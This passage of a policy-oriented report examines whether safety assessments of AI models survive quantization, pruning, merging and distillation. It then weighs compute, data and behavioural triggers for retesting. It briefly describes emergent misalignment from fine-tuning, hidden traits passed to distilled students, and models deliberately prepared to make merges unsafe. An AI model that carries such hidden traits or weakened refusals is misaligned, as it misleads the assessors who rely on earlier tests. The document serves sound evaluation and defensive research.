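Sadhu and colleagues also tested unlearning of the Harry Potter text and found almost no rebound, which conflicts with the earlier result, possibly because the two studies used different variants of the methods. The text and table of *Forgetting That Sticks* also give different figures for the rebound on WMDP, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Both studies still found models that passed an unlearning test at full precision but did worse on it once compressed.

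*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that lower scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, are only a proxy and do not show that a developer has removed a hazardous capability completely or robustly. This would be true even if the scores stayed low after the model was modified.

The pharmaceutical company is fairly safe from this problem. OpenAI filtered biology documents out of the training data for gpt-oss, so there was no later edit for rounding to remove. But the company's own fine-tuning and any later repairs it makes to the model's refusals are small edits, and quantization could weaken either of them.

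When the censorship in Perplexity's model returned at 8 bits, the cause may have been that rounding partly reversed the training that had removed it. This explanation is uncertain, since unlearning mostly survived at 8 bits in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

### Refusals at 8, 4 and 2 bits

Most compressed models have had no unlearning, but they usually have had refusal training, which quantization can also disturb. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists rated the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 1,067 risky questions. They rated 7.4 percent of answers unsafe at 16 bits, 7.8 percent at 4 bits and 13.5 percent at 2 bits. The share of answers that were gibberish or repeated text rose from 0.7 percent at 16 bits to 6.3 percent at 2 bits, so the 2-bit model had become worse in general.

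The 4-bit result came from a single quantization method, QUIK. The same study used an AI judge to compare four methods, and the judge agreed with the human raters 92 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to the same questions.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
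| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit quantization method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Llama also gave safer answers with AQLM at 2 bits than with QUIP# at 4 bits. A developer therefore can't pick a safe version based on the method or the number of bits.

Developers often check a compressed model's general quality first, but a model can keep its quality and still refuse far fewer harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 compressed versions of six models, none much larger than 7 billion weights. In nine versions, a standard measure of text quality fell by less than two points or even rose, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. In the most extreme case, a GPTQ version of the smallest Llama 3.2 model, the quality score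 rose by 8 points and refusals fell by 68.

The next table sorts the versions by format. Formats that start with Q belong to llama.cpp, popular software for running models on personal computers. The last column is based on an AI judge's labels, which differ somewhat from the refusal measure used in the column before it.

| Format | Approximate bits | Versions tested | Quality held but refusals fell by 10 points or more | Largest change in refusals, in points (AI judge) |
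|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

In the llama.cpp formats, refusals changed little until precision fell below 4 bits. AWQ and GPTQ did far worse than Q4_K_M at about the same size.

Quantization can also make a model refuse more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their quantized copies. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2 percent of the prompts in one test, up from 18.0 percent. In a different test, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of harmful prompts, down from 45.0 percent. But it also refused more harmless requests that were written in a suspicious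 style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change at 4 bits, and none of the three models did at 8 bits.

To find out why the two models had moved in opposite directions, Kaya tested whether any disturbance of that size would push Qwen towards compliance and Llama towards refusal. Kaya made copies with random changes to the weights, as large as the rounding errors. On average these copies behaved much like the originals, so the shifts came from the particular pattern of rounding errors. Different software rounds in different ways, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. Q4_K_M, for example, shifted neither Qwen nor Llama.

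That may also explain an apparent conflict between the two 2026 studies. Kadadekar found that AWQ cut refusals by 23 points in the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model, while Kaya found no significant change with AWQ in a model of the same name. The studies used different prompts and different software. Each had a single author and relied mostly on AI judges, so neither is conclusive about AWQ.

Some quantization methods include a round of training, which may weaken a model's refusals more than the rounding does. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods with ten harmless conversations as the training data. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3 percent of harmful instructions before quantization and with 17 to 42 percent at 4 bits, depending on the method. At 8 bits, where rounding errors are far smaller, it still complied with 15 to 42 percent. Gemma-7B-Instruct showed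 the same pattern. This suggests that much of the damage came from the training, as it does in ordinary fine-tuning. A company that buys a quantized model should ask whether the quantization included training.

The choice of original model can affect refusal rates more than the precision does. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared how often five models refused harmful medical requests. At 16 bits, the rates ranged from 10.2 to 74.9 percent, and quantization changed no model's rate by nearly as much as that gap. Two of the five refused substantially less often at 4 bits. One of them, the medical model Meditron-7B, already refused rarely at 16 bits, and its rate fell from 10.2 to 7.3 percent.

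Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 12 billion weights or fewer. Larger models seem to tolerate rounding better, but Perplexity's model had 70 billion weights and still changed at 8 bits. If the pharmaceutical company has enough memory, 8 bits is the safer choice. At any precision, it should run the same refusal tests on the uncompressed model and on the exact compressed file it will deploy.

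### The same accuracy with different answers

A model's average accuracy can stay the same after compression even if many of its answers change. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, it gets 50 of those wrong, but it gets 50 right that it used to get wrong. Its accuracy is still 70 percent, although its result has changed on 100 questions.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) quantized models from the Llama 2 and Yi families in six ways and tested them on seven standard benchmarks. Accuracy usually stayed within 2 percent of the original, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Only one of the six methods, an 8-bit version of GPTQ, produced almost no flips.

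The gains and losses nearly cancel out because a model tends to be less sure of its wrong answers, so they change more often. If the model gives one option a probability of 90 percent, a small disturbance won't change its choice, but if its top two options are at 36 and 34 percent, a small disturbance easily could. With one 4-bit method, Llama-2-70B changed 5.0 percent of its correct answers on a general knowledge test and 13.2 percent of its incorrect ones. Many of the changed wrong answers became correct by chance, which roughly made up for the correct answers that were lost.

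Newer work also finds that quantization can change a model's individual answers while barely changing its accuracy. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits changed 6.37 percent of its decisions but moved its accuracy by only 0.07 points, because 96 decisions changed from wrong to right and 94 from right to wrong. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites another study that compared models with their quantized versions, from 8 bits down to 2, and found that their answers diverged even where accuracy seemed unaffected.

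A compressed model can have the same average score as the original but get different questions right. These flips matter little if the original scored far below the danger threshold on a thousand questions, because a compressed version with the same average will still be far below it. But an assessor may have been reassured because the original always failed at one crucial step in making a pathogen. The compressed version might succeed at that step and fail somewhere harmless instead, without changing the average. The assessor should therefore repeat the few tests on which the conclusion depends and compare the answers one by one.

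### Pruning

Pruning deletes weights instead of rounding them, and the accuracy figures can be just as misleading. Dutta and colleagues tested three methods: dropping the last few layers of the network, removing individual weights (Wanda), and removing whole rows and columns from the weight matrices (SliceGPT). As they dropped more layers or removed more weights from Llama-2-13B, accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed, but the number of flips rose steadily. Flips were already common when SliceGPT had removed only a small part of the model. The experiments did not cover refusals or dangerous knowledge. Because pruning can remove part of an earlier safety edit, a developer has no good reason to trust old refusal results and should test the pruned model as if it had been heavily quantized.

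### Dangerous capabilities after compression

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that pruning and quantization will most likely make a model perform worse, so compression should lower dangerous capabilities if it changes them at all. If tests found that the original model was well below the danger threshold, that result should also hold for the compressed model, as long as the testers used a version of the original that didn't refuse requests.

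The direct evidence for this is thin and consists mainly of multiple-choice quizzes, most of which test general knowledge. None of the compression studies above measured whether a compressed model could guide someone through laboratory work or break into a network, which both take many steps. The effect of compression seems to depend on the kind of task. In larger models, Dutta and colleagues saw 2 to 4 percent of answers flip on trivia questions but 12 to 30 percent on mathematics problems that need several steps of reasoning. A long cyberattack may be at least as sensitive to compression as those mathematics problems. Errors would probably make the attack fail more often, and a model's capability score could change by more than a few points.

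Compression also makes a model cheaper to run, which may matter more to an attacker than a small loss of skill. If compression halves the cost of an attempted break-in, an attacker with a fixed budget can make twice as many attempts. A risk judgment that relied on the model being expensive or needing specialised hardware would need review, even if every capability score stayed the same.

### Merging, and which parent's assessment applies

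Merging starts from two or more models that may each have an assessment. The simplest merge of two parents, A and B, calculates each new weight as

w = λ × w_A + (1 − λ) × w_B

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets A's share. If a weight is 0.42 in A and 0.50 in B, an equal merge gives 0.46, which neither parent had. Whether the parents' test results are still a good guide depends on how much the parents differ.

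When both parent models reliably refuse harmful requests, the merged model often does too. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports a test of merges of all ten pairs of five task-specific models. The merged models almost never complied with direct requests for harmful help. But the requests made no attempt to get around refusals, and the Llama 2 models in the study complied with none of them, so the test was easy.

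*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its base model, which had not had that training. The mixing weight, λ, ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. As the base model's share grew, the merged models' scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, became less safe, then levelled off near the base model's score. On this evidence, the safer parent's test results can't be assumed to hold for the merged model.

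Scores on WMDP, by contrast, stayed almost flat, with Qwen answering between 60 and 62 percent of the questions correctly at every setting. This is some of the better evidence that merging doesn't change dangerous knowledge, but the two parent models had been through the same pre-training and so probably knew much the same things. We can infer little from it about merging a model trained on virology with one trained to use laboratory software. Such a merge might combine the two skills, and its makers would have to test for that.

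*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* also argues that a merge between a base model and its tuned version must be at least as safe as the base model. Since the base model is already public, the merge would add no new risk. The measured scores fit this claim, but two models and two benchmarks can't prove a general rule. A network with averaged weights also may not behave like an average of the two original models. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can deliberately prepare a model that passes safety tests alone but makes a merged model unsafe.

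Merging can cause problems that a refusal test would miss, even without any tampering. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes a small set of harmful or ambiguous prompts on which merged models drifted from their safety-trained parent. Many of the answers were not toxic enough for an automatic classifier to count them as failures. Some merging methods try to preserve safety training, but *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes their limits. Strong corrections often make the model less fluent and worse at its tasks, while mild ones may not fix enough. The survey describes the problem as unsolved for medical models in particular.

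A merged model shouldn't inherit either parent's assessment for refusals and general behaviour. For capabilities, a developer could reasonably start from the more dangerous parent's result. If both parents are far below the threshold and came from the same original with little specialised training, the merged model is probably below it too. If the pharmaceutical company merged two of its own fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's worst-case tests would also be relevant, because the merged model is another version that a modifier could make. But OpenAI made its test versions by training, so the pharmaceutical company would be assuming that merging can't increase capabilities more than that training did.

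### Distillation

A distilled model may share no weights with its teacher, so its link to the teacher's assessment is the weakest of all. The training data connects the two models. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, the student typically learns to match either the teacher's internal representations or the scores the teacher gives to each possible next word. It can also learn from text the teacher wrote.

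In every case the developer chooses the prompts, and the student learns the teacher's behaviour mainly on those prompts. Suppose the teacher refuses 99 percent of requests for malware, but the developer collects only its answers to mathematics problems. The training data then contain no refusals, so the student's response to a request for malware depends mostly on its starting model and how much training changed it. For refusals, the student is therefore closer to a fine-tuned version of its starting model than to a copy of its teacher. Refusal tests of DeepSeek's 8-billion-weight student should first compare it with Llama, its starting model, though Llama's results are only a baseline, as they would be for any fine-tuned version.

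But a student can also pick up traits from its teacher that aren't visible in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They told a teacher model to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. Then they fine-tuned a student on the numbers. The data never mentioned cats, yet the student sometimes acquired the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and working cat puns into its answers.

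Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers later found it in Gemma-3-4B. Researchers dispute how widely it applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA. If that is right, student models trained without LoRA may be much less likely to pick up hidden traits. This explanation is hard to check for the OpenAI models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

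The obsession with cats in the experiment is harmless, but worse traits might also pass through number sequences. If they can, a developer who distils from a teacher with known problems could not rely on the common safeguard of reading through its outputs and deleting anything objectionable. A bad propensity result for the teacher is therefore a reason to test the student for the same problem, however clean the data look. A good result for the teacher is much weaker evidence about the student, which may have kept bad traits from its starting model or acquired new ones in training, including emergent misalignment if the teacher's answers were often wrong.

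A distilled student can get dangerous capabilities from both its teacher and its starting model. A student trained on a teacher's biology answers may know far more biology than its starting model did. The teacher's score is a sensible first estimate of the student's upper limit in the fields the training data cover, but the student may exceed it by combining what it learns with knowledge that only its starting model had. If both models scored far below the danger threshold in a field and neither refused the questions, the developer could provisionally rely on those results for the student. If either scored near or above the threshold, the developer has to test the student directly, even if it is much smaller than its teacher.

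## Choosing a measure of change: compute, cost, data or behaviour

The kind of modification gives a rough idea of which tests to repeat, but a regulation or company policy needs a more definite trigger, a condition that requires a new assessment whenever a modification meets it. Williams and colleagues say that a good trigger should track risk closely, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many harmless changes. They were considering rules for downstream developers, but a company can use the same criteria to judge triggers for its own models.

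The table lists the main candidates. Most of the advantages and drawbacks come from their study.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main drawback | Known before the modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for the modification | Easy to measure | Misses cheap changes that raise risk | Yes |
| Money spent on it | Easy to measure | Misses cheap changes; depends on prices | Yes |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Easy to measure | Misses small harmful datasets and changes that use no data | Yes |
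| Type of data, such as material on pathogens | Targets training that is more likely to raise certain risks | Hard to separate dangerous material from ordinary biology | Yes |
| Changes to safety features | Fairly good guide to some risks | Gives no measure of how large the change is | Only if intended |
| Size or training compute of the original | Larger models are generally more capable | Gives no information about the modification | Yes |
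| Gain in capability | Probably a good guide to some risks | Requires tests of the modified model | No |
| Whether the original safety argument still holds | Probably a good guide to some risks | Usually requires tests of the modified model | Partly |

The triggers that are easiest to check mostly describe what the modifier did, while the better guides to risk describe the model that resulted.

### Compute and cost

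A modifier can estimate compute before training starts. The usual formula uses only the numbers of active weights and training tokens, and nobody has to agree on which tests to run. A high threshold also exempts hobbyists and small companies, because they rarely use much compute.

Compute figures can be hard to get. Williams and colleagues note that downstream developers can't always work out how much compute they used, and suggest the amount of fine-tuning data as an alternative. A threshold relative to the original model's training compute works only if the original developer has disclosed that figure. Outsiders may also have to guess how much compute a project used. For example, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the costs of several projects that trained models to reason, but infers the computing time of one, Open-Reasoner-Zero, from its public training scripts.

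A rule also has to define which training counts. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open language model, describes running each stage of post-training several times to try out different settings. Counting only the run that produced the released model would leave out much of that work. If the rule measured each run separately, a modifier could avoid an assessment by splitting a long run into short ones, so the rule should add up all training since the last assessment.

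A cost threshold has the same weaknesses as a compute threshold, and prices also change. DeepSeek assumed $2 per hour for the H800 chips it used for its V3 model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* used a price of $2.49 or more per hour for the similar H100 in April 2026. The DeepScaleR project reported spending only about $4,500 on its reasoning training, for 3,800 hours on an older chip, the A100. A threshold high enough to exempt most businesses would miss a project like that.

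The main objection to both measures is that a change that is small by either measure can still matter a great deal. For example, small adapters have caused emergent misalignment. For quantization, Pacchiardi and colleagues rule out compute, money and data as measures, which leaves only the strength of the quantization, measured, for example, by the number of bits.

### Cheap training with large effects

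*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) was an early attempt to compare the benefits of such techniques, using a measure called compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with C FLOP reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without the technique would need C′ FLOP of training to reach the same score. The gain is C′ / C. A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

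Most of the techniques reviewed had gains above 5 on some benchmark, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Toolformer's developers, for example, fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, using about 0.1 percent of the original compute. Toolformer then beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, although GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much compute to train.

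These gains are often narrow. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model that follows instructions, took about 0.3 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. It produced a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues took all their figures from other people's papers and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The general pattern, that a small share of compute can have a large effect, is more reliable than the individual numbers.

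The work dates from 2023, and developers have since put much more compute into post-training. DeepSeek's models show both the growth and its effect. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2,788,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), of which post-training took only 5,000, or 0.2 percent. DeepSeek then built a reasoning model, R1, from the same base model, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. Training an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone took 101,000 GPU-hours. Preparing data for fine-tuning took another 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000.

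The total of 147,000 GPU-hours is 5.3 percent of what V3 took. Without R1-Zero it is 1.6 percent, so even here the share depends on whether the rule counts R1-Zero. GPU-hours are also a rough substitute for FLOP, because a chip usually does fewer operations per hour when generating text than when training.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
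| Codeforces (percentile among human programmers) | 58.7 | 96.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 83.3 |
| C-SimpleQA (obscure facts, in Chinese) | 68.0 | 63.7 |

V3 had its own post-training, so it is not exactly the model that DeepSeek started from. R1-Zero gives a cleaner comparison. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during reinforcement learning, which took 3.6 percent as many GPU-hours as training V3.

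None of these benchmarks tests for dangerous capabilities. But GPQA includes biology and chemistry, and the jump in programming is large enough that nobody could reasonably apply a hacking assessment of V3 to R1 without new tests. R1's extra training used far less than one third of the original compute, the level at which the EU's guidelines generally presume a significant change. A 5 percent threshold would barely have covered R1, and it would also cover long training runs that make little difference to risk.

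R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, so each answer costs more to produce. Williams and colleagues list a rise in the cost of running a model as another possible trigger for a new risk assessment. This trigger would probably have flagged R1, and a developer can check for it by running the new model on a few hundred questions. But it would miss most of the fine-tuned and compressed models whose refusals weakened.

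Compute is still useful as a backstop. A modifier who uses a large share of the original compute has probably changed the model enough to justify new tests, and the number is available in advance. But a low number is not a reason to skip testing.

### Data, the original model and the safety argument

The type of data is a better indicator of specific risks. A company that trains a model on virology papers has an obvious reason to repeat the biology tests, whatever the training cost. But Williams and colleagues point out that it is difficult to draw a line between data about biological weapons and data about biology in general. A pharmaceutical company's lab reports could fall on either side. A trigger based on subject alone would also have missed the car maintenance advice that made GPT-4o misaligned, because the problem was that the advice was wrong.

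The size of the original model is most useful as a first filter. If the original was too weak to be dangerous and the change was small, a regulator can reasonably leave the modifier alone. But Williams and colleagues warn that a less advanced model could in theory pose an unacceptable risk if someone improved it enough.

The trigger closest to what an assessor wants to know is whether the original safety argument still holds. Some developers write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Whether a modification undermines the safety case depends on what the developer argued. If the developer argued that the model can't help with a cyberattack, a gain in hacking ability could undermine the case, but a loss of refusals would not. If the developer argued that the model reliably refuses, the reverse is true. Whoever modifies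 the model could then test only the facts the argument depends on.

This works only if the original developer has written down the argument and the conditions under which it holds, and has shared both with the people who modify the model. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. Later changes, such as retraining, need no new marketing submission if they follow the plan and meet criteria set in advance. An AI developer could similarly publish tests and minimum results for modified versions of its model. Modifiers would know what to check, and the developer would have to decide how much change is too much before anyone had a product waiting for release.

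### Combining triggers

Williams and colleagues propose a combination of measures. A downstream developer would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the developer either had knowingly and significantly weakened its safeguards or had other reasons to believe that the risk could have become unacceptable. Those reasons could include a warning from the upstream developer, a significant gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a large amount of compute. The developer would then have to register with the authorities and either show that the risk was still acceptable or take steps to reduce it.

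One proposal is to start with a very high compute threshold, such as 10 percent of the figure that brings an original model under regulation. If that figure were 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for modifications would be 10²⁴. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so V3 would not be regulated unless the authorities had included it for some other reason. Even if they had, the extra training that turned V3 into R1 used very roughly 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the threshold for modifications, so R1 could be covered only because of its gain in capability.

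The condition about safeguards has a bigger gap because it covers only developers who *knowingly* weaken them. Harmless fine-tuning and compression can also weaken refusals without anyone noticing. Developers who don't test for this won't know it has happened and so have no duties, which gives them an incentive not to test. Closing the gap requires at least some measurement of how the modified model behaves.

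### Comparing capability profiles

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to measure a change in behaviour directly, and they prefer to compare capability profiles. They wrote for officials who have to decide when a modified model is legally a new one.

A capability profile is a short list of numbers, each giving the model's level in one broad cognitive ability. Testers produce it by giving the model questions labelled by how much they demand of each ability, and measuring how its share of correct answers changes as the demands increase. Pacchiardi and colleagues use four abilities, taken from a companion study on how to recognise general-purpose models.

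Suppose the original has the profile (3.0, 2.5, 4.0, 3.5) and the modified version has (3.0, 2.5, 5.2, 3.6). The L1 distance adds up the differences, ignoring whether they are gains or losses:

|3.0 − 3.0| + |2.5 − 2.5| + |5.2 − 4.0| + |3.6 − 3.5| = 1.3

If policymakers had set a threshold of 1.0, the modified version would count as a new model.

Another option is to use only the largest single difference, which is 1.2 here. This shows whether any one ability has moved too far, but it can miss changes that build up over several modifications. If another modification raises the first ability from 3.0 to 3.9, the L1 distance from the original grows by 0.9, to 2.2, while the largest single difference stays at 1.2. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend the L1 distance for this reason. The L1 distances of successive modifications add up exactly to the total distance from the original, as long as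 no modification reverses part of an earlier one.

The L1 distance treats gains and losses in capability alike, which is a drawback for a risk assessment. A version with the profile (3.0, 2.5, 2.8, 3.4) is also 1.3 away from the original, but it is less capable. That may not matter to an official who only wants to know whether the model is different. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities should look at gains and losses separately.

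### Comparing answers one by one

The other method compares the two versions' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Simple agreement would be misleading, because two good models agree often just by both being right. The measure that Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend, Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement or CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

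Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If the models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and every question has k options, then

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers questions where both give the same wrong answer, assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options.

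If two versions are each right 80 percent of the time on a test with four options per question, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.653. If they choose the same option on 75 percent of the questions, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28. This is much closer to 0, the score for unrelated models, than to 1, the score for perfect agreement. If they agreed on 95 percent of the questions, CAPA would be about 0.86.

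The example uses a simplified form of CAPA, based only on the option each version chose. The full form uses the probability each version gives to every option, which makes it more informative but harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on every question and divides the rest evenly among the other three options. Comparing it with an exact copy gives an observed agreement of 0.8² + 3 × 0.067² ≈ 0.653, the same as the expected agreement, so CAPA is 0 although nothing has changed. In the full form, only a model that is certain of every answer can score 1 against its own copy. Anyone who uses the full form as a trigger should first compare the original model with itself and measure change from that score.

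Profiles and CAPA can give different results. A compressed model may get different questions right from the original while its level in every ability stays the same, so CAPA falls but the profile doesn't change. Conversely, a modified model may answer all the easier questions as before and improve only on the next level of difficulty. Most of its answers would match the original's, but its profile could change a lot.

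### Which measure suits a risk assessment

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles to CAPA because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do, and a profile reflects broad changes. CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. A few benchmarks wouldn't represent the model's overall behaviour, and a collection large enough to do so would be impractical. Profiles are also better at predicting performance on unfamiliar tasks, and the same tests can show whether a model is general-purpose.

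These are good reasons to use profiles for the legal question, but they count against using profiles to trigger new safety tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that a model that improves only at a few specific tasks would not count as new under this measure. Training on virology could cause that kind of improvement. They also note that answer-by-answer comparison can focus on one field. This makes it the better choice for a developer checking whether a biology finding still holds, provided the questions cover the skills that made biology a concern.

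Both methods leave out propensities. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a model that recommended urgent medical care 29.0 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 10.8 percent afterward. A model could change this way without losing any medical knowledge, so a capability profile might not show the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a propensity profile but leave the details to future work.

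They leave the threshold for either measure to policymakers, who may first need data on how many modified models would count as new at each threshold. Even an unmodified model gives somewhat different answers each time if it samples them at random, so the threshold can't be zero. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) says it is still uncertain how much change creates a new general-purpose model.

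### Testing whether cheap measures work

Measuring a profile takes effort, so Pacchiardi and colleagues would like to replace it with a cheaper measure wherever experiments show that the cheaper one predicts the same result. They propose five steps for each method of modification:

1. List the quantities that describe the modification, such as the number of bits in quantization or the amount of data in fine-tuning.
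2. Design experiments that vary these quantities systematically.
3. Apply the modifications to several models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
5. If some of the quantities predict this movement well enough, convert the threshold for profiles into a threshold for those quantities.

Under one proposal, a regulator could start with the few methods behind most modified models, thought to be LoRA fine-tuning, distillation and quantization. The proposal's example would compress GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits. All three models were out by early 2023, so a real study would need newer and larger ones.

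Several studies from 2026 have done parts of this for compression. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) comes close to the protocol in scale. Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models, using nine kinds of change, including quantization, pruning and random noise. The study measured how often a copy's most likely next token differed from the original's, rather than measuring capability profiles, and tested which simple statistic best predicted how often this happened.

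One candidate was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for the next token. The other was KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities and is the statistic developers usually report. Suppose the original model gives "yes" 60 percent and "no" 40 percent, and a modified copy gives each 50 percent. Total variation is 0.10 and KL divergence is 0.020. If the copy instead gives "yes" 40 percent and "no" 60 percent, total variation doubles to 0.20, but KL divergence quadruples to 0.081. A few tokens with large shifts can therefore dominate an average KL divergence.

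Total variation was close to the share of tokens that changed. That share was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95 percent of cases, so a copy with a total variation of 0.05 would change about 5 percent of its tokens. KL divergence was less reliable across different models and texts. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed models whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10 percent, KL divergence ranked the pair wrongly in 11 percent of cases and total variation in 1 percent.

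A modifier could report the number of bits without running the model, but that number did not determine the size of the change. With simple rounding to 4 bits, the median KL divergence was 0.108, but it reached 0.75 for some combinations of model and text. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) likewise found that a quantized model with more bits does not always behave more like the original.

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) links test scores to KL divergence, which takes little compute to measure. It describes an experiment that added growing amounts of random noise to models' weights and measured accuracy in reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, programming and finding information in long texts. Accuracy held steady while KL divergence stayed below 0.01, then fell roughly linearly as KL divergence rose. A developer could use this relationship to set a limit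 on KL divergence, much as the fifth step of the protocol requires.

Such a limit wouldn't be safe for refusals. Kaya found that random noise left refusals mostly unchanged while rounding errors of the same size shifted them, so a limit based on noise could be too lenient for real quantization. Measurement error is another problem. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that the standard KL divergence function in PyTorch, a popular software library, is least accurate for the quantized models closest to the original. These models are also the most likely to escape new testing.

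These studies cover compression and noise, and none tested dangerous capabilities. Fine-tuning would be harder to predict, because the content of the data matters as well as the amount, and even the random seed can change the result. Total variation and KL divergence are quick measurements of behaviour, but a modifier can't calculate them from training records alone, because they require running the original and modified models on the same text.

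### Screening before full testing

The main objection to behavioural triggers is that a developer would have to test the modified model to find out whether it needs testing, so a rule based on compute looks simpler. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that measuring behaviour could be moderately burdensome until someone finds effective measures that take less work.

The objection is weaker if the developer tests in two stages. The developer could first run a screening set of a few hundred questions automatically on both versions. Only a significant difference would lead to a full assessment, which can involve outside experts, simulated networks and fresh attempts to bring out dangerous abilities.

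*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly recommends that companies building products on language models keep a small, fixed set of important cases and past failures, and run it whenever the model version changes. The new version doesn't have to produce the same text, but the tests should pick up new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of private data. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, stores the test set with a hash, a short code calculated from the file, to confirm that every version gets the same questions.

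*RADE* (2026) suggests comparing the results by their drift rate, the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from refusing to answering. If the type of outcome changes for 12 of 300 requests, the drift rate is 4 percent. A change isn't necessarily bad, so someone has to read those 12 cases. The drift rate also misses changes within the same type of outcome, such as a correct answer that becomes wrong, so accuracy needs a separate check.

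The size of the set limits what it can detect. If behaviour changes on none of 300 representative requests, the true rate of change is probably below about 1 percent. That is enough for ordinary refusals but could miss rare misbehaviour. The developer should also run the set twice on the original model, because random sampling alone may produce some differences. A fixed set loses its value if its requests end up in the training data, which is one reason to add new requests each time, as *RADE* also recommends.

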